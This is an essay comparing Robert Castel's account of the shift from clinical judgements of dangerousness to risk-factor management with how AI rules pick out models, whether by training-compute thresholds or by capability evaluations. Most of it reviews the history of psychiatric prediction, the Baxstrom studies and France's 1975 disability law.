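# Castel's move from dangerousness to risk factors, and its echo in AI governance

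## Castel's question and the AI rules it is put to

Robert Castel (1933–2013) was a French sociologist who studied how psychiatrists, social workers and officials deal with people they regard as a problem. In the early 1980s he argued that psychiatrists had long tried to identify dangerous individuals, but administrators were beginning to manage whole populations by risk factors, which are recorded characteristics associated with a higher probability of some unwanted outcome. Legislators and companies now have to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models call for special precautions, and they want to decide before a model does serious harm. Some of their rules select models by the amount of computation used to make them, and others rely on tests of what a particular model can do. The people who write both sorts of rule constantly talk about risk, but whether the rules resemble what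 Castel described depends on how each one works.

### Castel and his three texts

Castel trained as a philosopher and turned to sociology under the influence of Pierre Bourdieu. According to Henckes and Lovell's obituary, *Robert Castel* (2013), he was close to the philosopher and historian Michel Foucault from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, when he wrote about psychiatry. He traced the French asylum back to a law of 1838. He also wrote a study of American psychiatry with his wife, the psychiatrist Françoise Castel, and Anne Lovell, who co-wrote the obituary. He took up other subjects after Françoise and their ally Franco Basaglia, the Italian radical psychiatrist, had died, and his later history of wage labour reached a much wider audience.

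Castel developed his argument about risk at the end of his psychiatric period and published it three times. He set it out most fully in *La Gestion des risques* ("The Management of Risks"), especially in the third chapter (Castel 1981). A short article, "De la dangerosité au risque", followed in 1983 in the journal *Actes de la recherche en sciences sociales*. He then used the same title in English for a chapter, "From dangerousness to risk" (Castel 1991). Although the chapter appeared in 1991, the developments he describes as current date from the early 1980s. He writes of Reagan's United States and of a French government commission's verdict from June 1981.

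Burchell, Gordon and Miller (1991) published Castel's chapter in *The Foucault Effect*, a collection about an idea from Foucault's lectures of 1978 and 1979. Foucault used "government" for any activity that aims to shape how people behave, and he coined "governmentality" for the practical methods and forms of knowledge that authorities use to govern people and populations. He thought political theorists paid too much attention to institutions and too little to practices. Castel's argument likewise concerns files, examinations and procedures more than laws or ministries. In *Risque(s) et gouvernementalité*, Chantraine and Cauchie (2006) count Castel's 1981 book among the French studies that pioneered the later research on governmentality, most of it by scholars outside France.

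Castel argues that new methods of prevention "dissolve the notion of a subject or a concrete individual" and put a combination of factors in its place. Psychiatrists used to look for dangerousness, a quality they ascribed to a particular person who might not have done anything yet, and they had to meet that person to find it. Under the newer methods, which Castel calls predetection, officials decide in advance which characteristics count as risk factors, search records for people who have them, and only then send somebody to look. For example, a driving instructor might sit beside a nineteen-year-old for an hour and conclude that he will cause an accident. An insurer who charges him a high premium because of his age, postcode and engine power has never seen him drive, and would charge anyone else with the same record the same amount. Castel thought that psychiatry and social work were moving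 from the instructor's method towards the insurer's, and that the professionals who meet people face to face were losing control to the managers who handle the data.

When the publisher reissued the book in 2011, Castel wrote in a new preface that events had confirmed his hypothesis to a degree no one could have foreseen when computing was in its infancy. This is weak evidence, because he was judging his own forecast and offered examples, from food scares to terrorism, rather than a test. He also softened his tone, granting that the hunt for risks could do a great deal of good, for instance in preventive medicine. But he wanted somebody to ask who constructs the combinations of data that mark out some people for special intervention, and where, how and for what purpose.

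### The terms that AI rules use

To train an AI model, a developer uses computers to process enormous quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The total measures how much computation was done, not how fast.

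A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. According to the Center for Data Innovation's summary, California's law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take just over three years to do that many.

"Frontier" is also used more loosely for a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reserves the word for a model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under that definition, a model stops being "frontier" once a better one has been widely deployed for a year, whereas a model above California's threshold stays above it however ordinary it becomes. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* traces how this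 comparative technical term became a label for a safety problem, so that calling a model "frontier" already implies that it is dangerous.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than measuring the compute used to train it. Evaluators might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or check whether its advice would help a novice handle a dangerous pathogen. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Developers set many of these thresholds themselves in published policies called safety frameworks, which tie each level to particular safeguards.

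A regulator has practical reasons to select models for scrutiny before knowing whether any of them is harmful. Some possible harms are too severe to wait for, and nobody has the time or the experts to examine every model closely. Training compute is an easy first filter to apply, because developers can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, defends compute thresholds on this basis, as one of the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models and trigger further scrutiny. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without such a filter, the same duties would fall on start-ups, to the benefit of the largest companies.

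Any such criterion will select some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. Supporters of compute thresholds expect both kinds of error. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which sets out the advantages and limits of the measure, acknowledges that some models with very high compute may pose minimal concerns while certain low-compute models could present significant risks. Experts have also not agreed on where to set thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, describe thresholds as a possible tool for deciding when a model warrants further assessment or safeguards, but find it still unclear which ones would be appropriate.

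When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he described a choice close to Castel's. He asked whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on an evaluation of the system's actual risks. The first option looks like scoring a record and the second like examining the case, but both are forecasts. Evaluators who find that a model can attack a network still have to guess whether anyone will use it for that, much as a psychiatrist who had diagnosed a patient still had to guess whether the patient would ever strike.

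### Four questions for any method of selection

Castel's contrast between dangerousness and risk factors combines several differences. Anyone applying it to a new field first has to separate them, which can be done with four questions.

| Question | Judging a dangerous individual | Managing by risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| What is judged? | A particular person | A category: everyone whose record shows certain characteristics |
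| On what evidence? | An examination in person | Factors already on record |
| Who decides? | The practitioner who examined the person | The administrator who set the criteria |
| What follows? | Confinement or treatment of that person | A visit, a check or a placement for whomever the criteria select |

A method may take its answers from both columns. For example, a psychiatrist may examine every patient in person while an official who meets none of them decides where they go. Rules for AI may well be mixed in the same way.

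Castel wrote about people, who can suffer an injustice when officials treat them as instances of a category. The AI rules judge models, which are artefacts, and the duties fall on the companies that trained them. The model may also be the wrong thing to judge. According to an objection published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, which engineers call scaffolding, and the risks come partly from that software and from the computing power that runs the whole system. If so, a law that judges only the model would assess just one component of the system.

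Assessing dangerousness means examining the case itself, while assessing risk factors means looking up facts about it. Training compute is one such fact. A capability evaluation seems closer to an examination, but when evaluators run every model through the same fixed tests and report a score, an official can treat that score as one more entry in a file.

In Castel's account, the practitioner is the professional who examines or treats the case in person, such as a psychiatrist or social worker. The administrator is the official or manager who sets the criteria and decides what to do with the cases that meet them. An evaluator who tests an AI model is somewhat like the practitioner. A legislator who writes a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a statute is in the administrator's position, as is an executive who sets a capability threshold.

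A crude criterion is much easier to defend when it leads only to a closer look. Transformer relies on this when it calls compute thresholds a sensible first step. A rule that imposed a ban based on a number alone would need far better evidence that the number tracks harm.

### Earlier readings of AI regulation through the history of risk

In *Risky Applications*, Galan and Schmidt examine the concept of risk in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. They use genealogy, a method Foucault also practised, which studies how a concept historically acquired its present meaning and effects. The proposal banned some practices, such as social scoring, required checks for a list of high-risk uses, and left most other applications almost unregulated. Galan and Schmidt see it as continuing European product safety law, and they stress the influence of the private actors who write technical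 standards. Castel traced a different history. If the Act's idea of risk comes from the inspection of machinery and toys, its likeness to the management of psychiatric populations could be a coincidence of vocabulary. The proposal also classified AI by what people use it for, and the Act that the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024 added a compute threshold.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) starts from the theory of regulation, chiefly the work of Julia Black, and questions the basis of the EU AI Act's risk categories. Risk conventionally means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its impact. The Act ranks AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, but Fry can find no clear account of how anyone worked out the probabilities. Fry doubts that anyone could do so for frontier models, since neither the harms nor their likelihood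 is known. This seems right for catastrophes, but less so for harms that evaluators can reproduce in trials or that have begun to occur, because those can be counted. Castel's risk factors were statistical correlations, which require a population of past cases. There is no comparable population of past AI catastrophes, so a compute threshold might look like a risk factor but lack the frequency data needed to be one.

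Counting would still involve choice. Fry's best example is food safety, where scientists understand the hazards well. Inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worked under the same European rules but used very different scoring methods and reached different evaluations.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), by contrast, criticizes regulators for treating risks as attributes of AI systems. In Castel's terms, this would place AI regulation with the older psychiatry, which located danger within the individual, rather than with the newer management of abstract factors. These critics do not use Castel's contrast, but their descriptions would put AI regulation on different sides of it.

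Nobody seems to have applied Castel's argument to compute or capability thresholds. Searches of the web and of preprints for his name alongside these terms found no such work, which is modest evidence that none exists. This report therefore has to work out the comparison from two literatures that developed separately: the sociology of psychiatry and social administration, and the technical and legal writing on AI models.

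## How psychiatrists judged an individual dangerous

When a nineteenth-century psychiatrist judged a patient dangerous, he inferred this from the patient's symptoms, predicted that the patient would do something violent, and had him confined before he could do it. Castel therefore regards the main laws on compulsory confinement, such as the French law of 1838 and the Italian law of 1904, as preventive. People close to the patient noticed a symptom and raised the alarm, and the authorities moved him to an asylum where he could not carry out the threat. The French law also solved a difficulty for the courts. They could not imprison an insane person, because he was not responsible for his acts, but officials thought it unsafe to leave him at large. The law let them confine him for treatment and hold him as securely as in a prison.

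### An illness with no symptom but the crime

The inference from symptom to danger was hardest to defend when there had been no symptoms. Foucault discusses such cases in "The Dangerous Individual", a 1978 lecture collected in *Politics Philosophy Culture*. Between about 1800 and 1835, doctors and lawyers in several countries argued over a series of killings that nobody could explain. Henriette Cornier, a servant in Paris, persuaded a neighbour to leave a daughter with her for a while, then killed the child. She had prepared the killing, did not try to hide it and could give no reason for it.

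Psychiatrists diagnosed homicidal monomania, an insanity that showed itself only in the crime, yet claimed that a specialist could detect its warning signs in advance. Foucault thinks the diagnosis had very little scientific support and caught on because it was useful to psychiatrists, who were then trying to establish their right to confine patients. If madness could combine "a maximum of consequences, a minimum of warning", then an expert had to examine even quiet patients.

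Judges mostly disliked the diagnosis, but they had begun to need some account of the offender. Under older penal systems, the horror of the punishment reflected the horror of the crime. The reformers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries wanted punishment to change the criminal, so courts had to know why he had acted. In one case from Alsace, a destitute woman killed her daughter during a famine and cooked part of the body. The prosecutor argued that she could not be insane because hunger gave her a motive, and the state executed her. Courts had previously used doctors only to certify obvious madness. Now they wanted "specialists in motivation", as Foucault puts it, who could say how the act fitted the person's character and habits.

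Foucault builds this history on a handful of notorious trials and on what doctors and lawyers wrote about them. According to *Dangerousness and the dangerous individual in French historiography*, historians since the late 2000s have paid more attention to patients' own points of view and studied areas he left unexplored. His lecture is probably a better guide to what psychiatrists claimed they could do than to how ordinary patients came to be locked up.

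### A quality in the person, or a probability

Castel finds a paradox in the idea of dangerousness. A psychiatrist who calls a man dangerous is describing him as he is now, but can mean only that he may do something later, and the claim is proved only if he does it. Castel concludes that there can only be "imputations of dangerousness", hypotheses that connect present symptoms with a future act. Past violence does not remove the uncertainty, because someone still has to guess whether the person will be violent again. Calm behaviour does not remove it either. Three doctors who reported to the French interior minister on the asylums in 1874 wrote of calm patients: "Harmless today, they may become dangerous tomorrow."

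The paradox is less strict than Castel makes it sound, and seems to come more from missing evidence than from logic. A glass can be called fragile before anyone drops it, because people have seen many similar glasses break. A claim that a patient is dangerous needs the same kind of support, from a count of what similar patients went on to do, and the psychiatrists Castel describes had no such count.

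The idea of dangerousness began outside medicine. Debuyst (1984), in *La notion de dangerosité, maladie infantile de la criminologie*, defines it as the probability that an individual will commit an offence, usually one against people or property. He thinks people can estimate that probability without speaking of dangerousness, a word that carries an older political aim of controlling beggars, vagrants and other groups that the authorities found hard to manage. An assessor who sets out to find dangerousness will keep the facts that bear on it and ignore whatever would complicate the picture. Voruz, in *Comment les sociétés « se débarrassent de leurs vivants »*, quotes Foucault's remark that being dangerous is neither an offence, nor an illness, nor a symptom. In Foucault's account, a judge who does not know what to do with a defendant asks a psychiatrist whether the man is dangerous, and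 the psychiatrist answers even though the question is not a psychiatric one.

### Why doubt favoured confinement

In a doubtful case, a psychiatrist could err by confining a patient who would never have hurt anyone or by releasing one who then attacked somebody. Castel argues that only the second mistake ever comes to light.

| | Patient would have been violent | Patient would not have been violent |
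|---|---|---|
| **Psychiatrist confines** | Correct, but nobody can observe the violence that he prevented | False alarm, which nobody can observe either |
| **Psychiatrist releases** | Missed case: the attack is public and people blame the psychiatrist | Correct, but nothing happens that anyone would report |

When a psychiatrist confines a patient, he cannot tell whether the confinement was necessary unless the patient attacks someone inside the asylum. He learns instead from the patients he releases, especially those whose crimes are reported in the newspapers. Castel quotes a French psychiatrist who wrote in 1848, about such reports, that there would be no such accidents to deplore if doctors did not wait for lunatics to commit a serious crime before confining them.

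The same thing happened in Albany, New York, more than a century later. *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, by Steadman, describes four local defendants who had been treated in state mental hospitals. After their release, police arrested two of them for killings. A third killed himself in jail, and the fourth ranted in court for twenty minutes. The Albany newspaper concluded that the people running the state's hospitals should not hold their jobs if they could not recognise potentially violent patients. No newspaper could have reported on the patients still in hospital who would have been harmless at home, because nobody knew who they were. Steadman, who worked for the state's mental health department, thought there were tens of thousands of such patients in the United States each year. He could not have counted them, but his own research gave him some reason to think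 the number was large.

Leaning towards confinement can be reasonable. A psychiatrist who would accept nine needless confinements to prevent one serious attack should confine anyone whose chance of attacking is above one in ten. But to apply that rule, he has to know the chance and count each needless confinement as a real harm. If nobody will ever blame him for a false alarm, he has a personal reason to confine at almost any probability. A developer who cannot prove that an AI model is safe may face a similar choice.

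American criminal courts weigh the two mistakes the other way round, at least in principle. Steadman cites the maxim that it is better to let a thousand guilty people go than to imprison one innocent person, and observes that it seems to lose its force once someone links danger with mental illness. Yet judges and legislators had made dangerousness a condition of commitment partly to restrain doctors. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a physician could put someone in an American asylum by signing a slip of paper. In 1845 a Massachusetts court ruled that an asylum could hold a patient named Josiah Oakes only as long as his own safety, the safety of others or his recovery required it. Commitment laws later adopted danger as a criterion, so psychiatrists had to predict it, whether or not they knew how, when they wanted to admit a patient.

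People held as dangerous also find it very hard to show that they are not. Voruz gives an example from England, where a 2003 law expanded the use of indeterminate sentences for public protection. Prisoners who had served their minimum term had to show that they were no longer dangerous before they could leave. Thousands could not, because the evidence might have come from rehabilitation courses that prisons reserved for inmates with long fixed sentences. Parliament abolished the sentence for new cases in 2012, and Voruz suspects that the cost mattered more than the injustice.

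### Attempts to prevent without confining

Castel thought the older method could never become a general policy of prevention, partly because of its cost. Psychiatrists were often wrong, and they could examine only one patient at a time. The number of people confined in France levelled off at around 100,000, which was large but still small compared with all the dangers psychiatrists now thought they saw. The diagnosis of monomania had led them to look for hidden disorders of will and instinct, so the number of suspects kept growing. In 1912, two psychiatrists described some people as too lucid for the asylum and too irresponsible for prison, but surely too harmful to be left free.

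Bénédict Morel, a French psychiatrist best known for the theory that families degenerate from one generation to the next, had tried another approach in the 1850s. He compared rates of mental illness and other abnormalities among the poorest people and related them to living conditions, including bad food, alcohol and overcrowded housing. Castel recognises this as reasoning about risk, because Morel looked for statistical correlations and wanted the authorities to keep a special watch on these populations. Morel asked the prefect of the Seine-Inférieure department to help him get inside families' homes to compile his statistics.

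He lacked, according to Castel, a technique for acting on the results. He distinguished locking people up, which was defensive, from true prevention, but by prevention he meant improving the minds, bodies and morals of patients already in the asylum, so that fewer would relapse after they left. He called his programme "generalized moral treatment", after the standard therapy for individual patients, as if doctors only had to give more of it. His figures showed that insanity was more common among the poor, but not which household to visit, and he knew no way of helping people except by taking charge of them in person.

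Eugenicists did have a technique, sterilisation. Castel thinks that they too were reasoning in terms of risk, because they cared less about what a particular person might do than about what that person might pass on to descendants. They could also apply sterilisation far more widely than confinement. In 1914 the president of the American Psychiatric Association proposed sterilising every "feeble-minded" person, habitual criminal and confirmed drunkard, and compared the likely effect to wiping out smallpox by vaccinating the whole world. Many American states passed sterilisation laws. But nobody had shown that most of these conditions were hereditary, and the movement lost its scientific standing before the Nazis' crimes discredited it morally and politically. Castel thinks that without Nazism it would probably have flourished.

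Eugenics has features of both sides of Castel's contrast. Its supporters selected people by category and justified this with claims about populations, as risk managers later did. But they believed the danger was inside the person, in the form of bad heredity, and a surgeon still had to operate on each individual.

Lawyers were making a similar mixture at about the same time. The second half of Foucault's lecture describes Italian criminologists of the 1880s who argued that courts should ask how dangerous an offender was instead of how free he had been. In 1889, one of them proposed that a commission of medical experts should make the decision instead of advising a judge. Few jurists would go that far, but Foucault argues that they found a usable version of the idea in the law of industrial accidents. An employer might have to compensate an injured worker even though nobody was at fault, because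 running the business had created the risk. By the same reasoning, a court could hold an offender responsible for the risk his personality created, whether or not he had freely chosen to do wrong. The Belgian jurist Adolphe Prins and others built a theory of "social defence" on this basis.

Foucault objected that judging people dangerous gave society a claim over them because of what they are, although modern criminal law was supposed to punish only what they do. Jurists were already talking about risk by 1910, but they meant something an expert would find by studying one individual.

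Castel's last example is the psychiatrist Gerald Caplan, whose work shaped preventive psychiatry in the United States a century after Morel. Caplan wanted psychiatrists to advise legislators and administrators, help to change laws, and influence public attitudes through schools and the mass media, which he called "primary prevention". Castel questioned what qualified them to do this, since psychiatrists are trained to treat patients and have to compete with specialists who know more about schools or the environment. He thought critics who feared a psychiatric empire greatly overestimated the profession's power. Like Morel, Caplan understood that social conditions produced the risk but had no means of his own to act on them.

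### The Baxstrom patients

Castel calls the psychiatrists' diagnoses fallible, but his chapter gives no figures for how often they were wrong. Measuring this requires releasing people whom psychiatrists would have kept, which happened because of a United States Supreme Court ruling in 1966. New York had held Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended, without the safeguards that other patients had. The Court ruled that this denied him the equal protection of the laws. The state then moved 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals.

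New York had detained these 967 patients, supposedly some of the most dangerous mental patients in the state, for an average of 14 years. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed them for four and a half years. Steadman reports that 20 per cent assaulted someone in that time, counting assaults that caused no injury but excluding self-defence. Only 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital between 1966 and 1970.

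That is strong evidence against the belief that such people needed maximum security, but weaker evidence about what they would have done if free, because most were not. Steadman and Keveles (1972), in *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients*, found that after four years about half were in civil mental hospitals, 27 per cent were living in the community and 14 per cent had died. Hospital staff may have prevented some assaults, but they would also have noticed minor ones that nobody would record in a city street. The patients had also grown older during their long detention, and some may have recovered. The state did not use fresh predictions to choose whom to move, so there was no comparison group of patients whom psychiatrists had judged safe.

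It is also hard to say how many of the original judgements were wrong. A psychiatrist who says that a patient will attack someone is wrong if the patient never does. But if he says only that there is a one-in-five chance, he should expect four out of five such patients to remain peaceful, so no single patient's behaviour can prove him wrong. Researchers can test the probability only by counting how many attacks occurred among a large number of patients who received the same judgement, which means treating each patient as a member of a category.

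Harms other than violence can also follow a release, and a study that counted only assaults would record those releases as successes. Rappeport reports in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* that Johnnie Baxstrom died of an epileptic seizure less than a month after he was freed, apparently without having taken his medication.

Cocozza and Steadman then ran a better test of psychiatrists' judgement. They studied people in New York who faced serious charges but were unfit to stand trial. Two court-appointed psychiatrists had assessed them as either dangerous or not, and the researchers followed both groups for three years through hospital and arrest records. Among those who reached the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" people for a violent crime (14 per cent) and 11 of the 70 "not dangerous" people (16 per cent). In hospital, the people judged dangerous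 were slightly more assaultive, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 24 violent arrests, the researchers could have missed a modest difference, and arrest records leave out violence that never reached the police. Even so, if a judgement can lead to years of confinement, the two groups should differ more clearly than this.

Steadman also discusses the best result in favour of psychiatric prediction, from a team led by Harry Kozol at a Massachusetts centre for dangerous offenders. Of the patients the team recommended for release, 8 per cent committed another violent offence, compared with about 35 per cent of those whom courts freed against its advice. But some of the patients in the first group had been free for a much shorter time, so they had had less opportunity to reoffend. And nearly two-thirds of those freed against the team's advice committed no further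 recorded violent offence, though the team had considered them too dangerous to release. One psychiatrist defended his colleagues by asking who could do any better. Steadman replied that a law permitting detention on the basis of a prediction requires the prediction to be accurate enough, even if nobody else could make a better one.

In 149 reports that explained why a defendant was dangerous, the New York psychiatrists most often cited delusional or impaired thinking, which appeared in 56 per cent. The next most common reasons were the current charge, at 30 per cent, and then an assault potential that the psychiatrist had inferred. Only 6 per cent mentioned an actual assault on another person since the arrest. Among defendants diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, the psychiatrists found 33 of the 39 charged with a violent crime dangerous, but only 6 of the 17 charged with other felonies.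 For those defendants, the charge seems to have strongly influenced what was supposed to be a clinical opinion.

Debuyst describes something similar in Canada, where Montreal researchers asked practising criminologists how they judged whether a client was dangerous. They said they looked at the offence, the person's record, his social ties and his work. The American sociologist Ernest Burgess had used the same sort of information in 1929 to build tables for predicting reoffending. The criminologists still met their clients in person, but most of the information they relied on was available in the file.

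## How risk factors replace the individual in Castel's account

If most of what an assessor relies on is already in the file, an official can start with the file and decide later whether anyone needs to meet the person. Castel thought general medicine had been moving this way for years, as examining a patient increasingly meant examining records. Specialists who never met one another added their findings to a patient's record, and the diagnosis came from comparing them. The psychoanalyst Michael Balint called this "the collusion of anonymity".

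Castel thought administrators were taking the same change much further in psychiatry and social work. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it contains seven claims:

1. A risk no longer depends on a particular danger in a particular person.
2. Preventive policy targets a combination of factors instead of a person.
3. Officials can keep watch on people without anyone being in their presence.
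4. The possible grounds for intervening multiply without limit.
5. The specialists who assess people no longer have to treat them.
6. Professionals who meet people face to face become subordinate to administrators.
7. Administrators send people down different paths according to their profiles.

Most of Castel's evidence for claims 1 to 4 comes from GAMIN, the French system for screening infants. He relies on a 1975 French disability law for claims 5 and 7, and on the history of mental health policy for claim 6. None of his examples shows all seven claims.

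### A combination of factors (claims 1 and 2)

Earlier psychiatrists looked for a danger inside the patient, but officials now looked for what Castel calls "a combination of abstract factors". The factors are abstract because each one, such as being under seventeen or being foreign, applies to many people who may have nothing else in common. They can also be of different kinds, so a mother's illnesses count alongside her occupation and marital status.

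Suppose, to use invented figures, that 50 families out of 1,000 will run into serious difficulty, and that 100 of the 1,000 share three recorded characteristics. If 15 of those 100 are among the families in difficulty, families with all three characteristics have a 15 per cent risk, three times the average. That is useful to know, but an official who sends a social worker to all 100 will reach 85 families that won't run into serious difficulty and miss 35 that will. The calculation does not concern any one family. Castel's chapter contains no figures like these for any real scheme.

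Officials still begin by defining the dangers they want to prevent, and they choose risk factors accordingly. But people can now come under suspicion without showing any symptom.

Castel goes further and writes that "there is no longer a subject". By a subject he means a person with a life and a will of her own, whom a psychiatrist or social worker could get to know. His claim fairly describes how officials select cases from records, but it is too strong for what happens next. Castel concedes that intervening no longer means targeting an individual "or at least not to begin with". Eventually a social worker visits a particular family, and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

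Combining risk factors does not always remove the person. Martin (2013), in *Penser la vulnérabilité. Les apports de Robert Castel*, describes how specialists in old age try to identify "frailty", a state in which a patient is likely to become disabled. They look for several signs together, including weight loss, weakness, poor balance and slowness, because they do not think one is enough. But a doctor has to measure these signs on the patient. Castel's first two claims fit best when the factors are facts an official can look up without seeing the person.

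### Watching from a distance (claims 3 and 4)

In predetection, the search of records that Castel described, an official looking for children who might have some problem later can list all the newborns with very young mothers without seeing any of them. Ordinary early detection looks for something already present in a particular child, as when a doctor tests a newborn's blood for a disease.

Older forms of surveillance required the watcher to be present. Foucault's example was the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell. The prisoners could not tell when the guard was watching, but he had to be in the same building. Castel finds the same requirement in barracks, factories, boarding schools and psychiatric hospitals. The police had long kept secret files on people they were not watching, but Castel thought it was new for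 officials to do this openly and call it science.

Doctors still had to examine the infants to produce the records that GAMIN searched, so professionals and families had plenty of contact. Castel's account is better understood as describing a division of labour, in which one person meets the family and another, who has only the data, decides whether the family needs attention.

Castel's fourth claim is that this way of thinking has no natural stopping point, because nobody can be certain that any situation is free of risk. The number of possible risk factors seems to support him, since a file with twenty yes-or-no entries allows more than a million combinations, any of which might be associated with something unwanted. But most combinations would describe too few people for anyone to measure the association, and every alert costs money to follow up. Castel had argued that cost kept confinement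 from becoming a general policy. The same argument applies to home visits, though less strongly, since a visit is far cheaper than years in an asylum.

He also considers a growing range of hazards outside the person, such as tobacco, poor diet, road accidents, pollution and the weather. At a conference on the French Riviera, speakers were indignant that nobody had paid enough attention to earthquakes. Castel grants that the danger may be real, but notes that a campaign against it can create a new body of experts, raise building costs, put off tourists and make people anxious. He complains that those who promote prevention never count the harm it does.

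That complaint is reasonable, but the earthquake example does not support his claim about risk factors. An engineer who strengthens a building does not search anyone's record or need to predict when an earthquake will come. Castel has combined two developments that could each happen without the other: officials can use more facts to select people, and governments worry about more kinds of accident.

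The fourth claim is the first that mainly describes a tendency. Castel writes of a "potentially infinite" multiplication, but in one of his examples a government held back. A report commissioned by President Nixon proposed testing every American child aged six to eight for violent tendencies and treating those who showed them, with measures ranging from counselling to compulsory camps. Nixon asked for advice on the proposal in 1969, and the director of the National Institute of Mental Health replied that the tests were not good enough to give credible results. According to Castel, systematic testing in the United States still covered only limited groups in the early 1980s. He thought France had gone further because its centralised government could introduce a scheme across the whole country.

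### Assessment without treatment: the 1975 law (claim 5)

Psychiatrists had traditionally treated the people they diagnosed. In the nineteenth century this meant confining them in an asylum, often for life. By the 1960s, French and American reformers wanted a single local team to look after each patient from prevention to aftercare, a principle they called continuity of care. Castel did not think the practice of treating those diagnosed had ended, but he saw a growing number of situations in which specialists assessed people they would never treat.

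His main example is the French law of 30 June 1975 "in favour of handicapped persons", which affected around two million people. It created two commissions in each *département*, one for children and one for adults. These commissions decided who counted as disabled, which benefits they could have and what kind of school, workshop or institution they should go to. Simone Veil, the health minister, told the Senate that in future the people considered disabled would be those the commissions recognised as disabled. Doctors and psychologists still examined people and wrote reports that could settle a person's future, but they might have nothing more to do with that person.

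Castel illustrates this with the *centre d'aide par le travail*, or work-help centre, where disabled people worked under less pressure than in an ordinary firm. He says there was "nothing medical about it". The Sénat's *Projet de loi d'orientation en faveur des personnes handicapées* (1975), the final text of the law, shows that he exaggerated. It required these centres to offer medical, social and educational support as well as work. It also created establishments for adults who needed constant care, and allowed young children with disabilities to receive early treatment from doctors and other specialists. The law supports only the narrower point that the people who assessed someone did not have to provide the care.

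The commissions also could not legally treat anyone as just a file. They had to summon the disabled adult, or the child's parents, who could bring somebody to help them. They had to give reasons for their decisions, review them periodically and include on their list any suitable establishment that the person preferred and that had room. People could appeal, and in some cases an appeal suspended the decision. Judging whether administrators had replaced the individual with a record requires knowing whether a hearing lasted an hour or two minutes. The Sénat text cannot show this, and Castel does not say.

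The commissions assessed existing disabilities in people who had applied for help, or for whom someone else had applied, so they did not practise predetection either. An authority can therefore separate assessment from treatment without using risk factors.

### Practitioners and administrators (claim 6)

Castel adds that specialists held the majority on the technical committees that prepared files under the 1975 law, while representatives of government departments held the majority on the commissions that made the decisions. The law left the membership of the commissions to later regulations, but it required the commissions to include people nominated by outside organisations, such as parents' associations for the children's commissions and trade unions for the adults'.

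Conflict between practitioners and administrators was nothing new, and Castel thought it had usually followed a pattern with four phases:

1. Practitioners faced with everyday problems work out a new arrangement by trial and error, as Philippe Pinel and his successors did in Paris hospitals before the asylum had a legal basis.
2. They ask the authorities to make it official. Jean-Étienne Esquirol, for example, reported to the interior minister in 1819 on the state of hospitals for the insane and the reforms they needed.
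3. After years or decades of bargaining, the government adopts a policy. The French asylum law of 1838 was one such decision. Others were the French ministerial circular of 1960, which made local teams responsible for all the patients in a geographical "sector", and the American act of 1963 on community mental health centres.
4. The practitioners become disillusioned and accuse officials of betraying their intentions or refusing them money, forgetting that they helped to build the system.

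In this pattern, practitioners and administrators were almost equal. Practitioners could charm an administrator, find a way round a regulation or threaten to make trouble. Castel thought some had even turned their official powers against the institution that employed them. Italian psychiatrists had campaigned against asylums by changing their own practice, and in 1978 parliament passed Law 180, which provided for closing Italy's psychiatric hospitals.

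In the early 1980s, Castel argued that professionals who were trying to change psychiatric institutions were losing real power they had once held. He did not claim that psychiatrists had always served the state. In *De l'intégration sociale à l'éclatement du social* (Castel, 1988), he recalls his own alliance with these professionals and dismisses the slogan "psychiatrist-cop", popular with French radicals after 1968, as intellectually poor.

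Castel argued that psychiatrists lost power to managers because they lost control of information. A psychiatrist who knew and treated a patient could once decide how to use that knowledge. Now the psychiatrist sends an assessment to a manager, whose computer combines it with data from elsewhere. The psychiatrist may never learn what the manager did with the assessment, which makes it hard to bargain over the decision.

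Castel's explanation is plausible, but his evidence for a break with the past is thin. He reports that most practitioners increasingly opposed the 1975 law because it threatened their professions. But we would expect professionals to feel betrayed in his fourth phase anyway, so their protests cannot show that this time was different. He needed to show that practitioners had no part in designing the system, or that they could no longer influence how it worked. He describes the old relationship as "in the course of breaking up", so he is predicting a break more than reporting one.

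### Different paths for different people (claim 7)

Some French writers of the time predicted a "dual" or "two-speed" society, in which some people would work in fiercely competitive businesses and those who could not keep up would have marginal activities that served as a refuge or a dump. Castel thought that in one sense this society already existed, since many people were unemployed and the unofficial economy was large. But it had come about blindly, through competition, failures in education and the closure of firms. He asked whether administrators might one day plan it, by assessing people's abilities and deficiencies and directing each person to a suitable place.

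Unlike confinement or welfare, such a policy would let authorities guide people towards less demanding lives without taking charge of them. Previously, authorities had shut undesirable people away or tried to reform them. Castel expected the new approach to appeal to governments that were cutting welfare spending, with Reagan's as the extreme case. In his 1988 article looking back on his work of the 1970s, he similarly argues that modern forms of control mostly limit their use of direct coercion and leave people to choose how they will submit to constraints they cannot escape.

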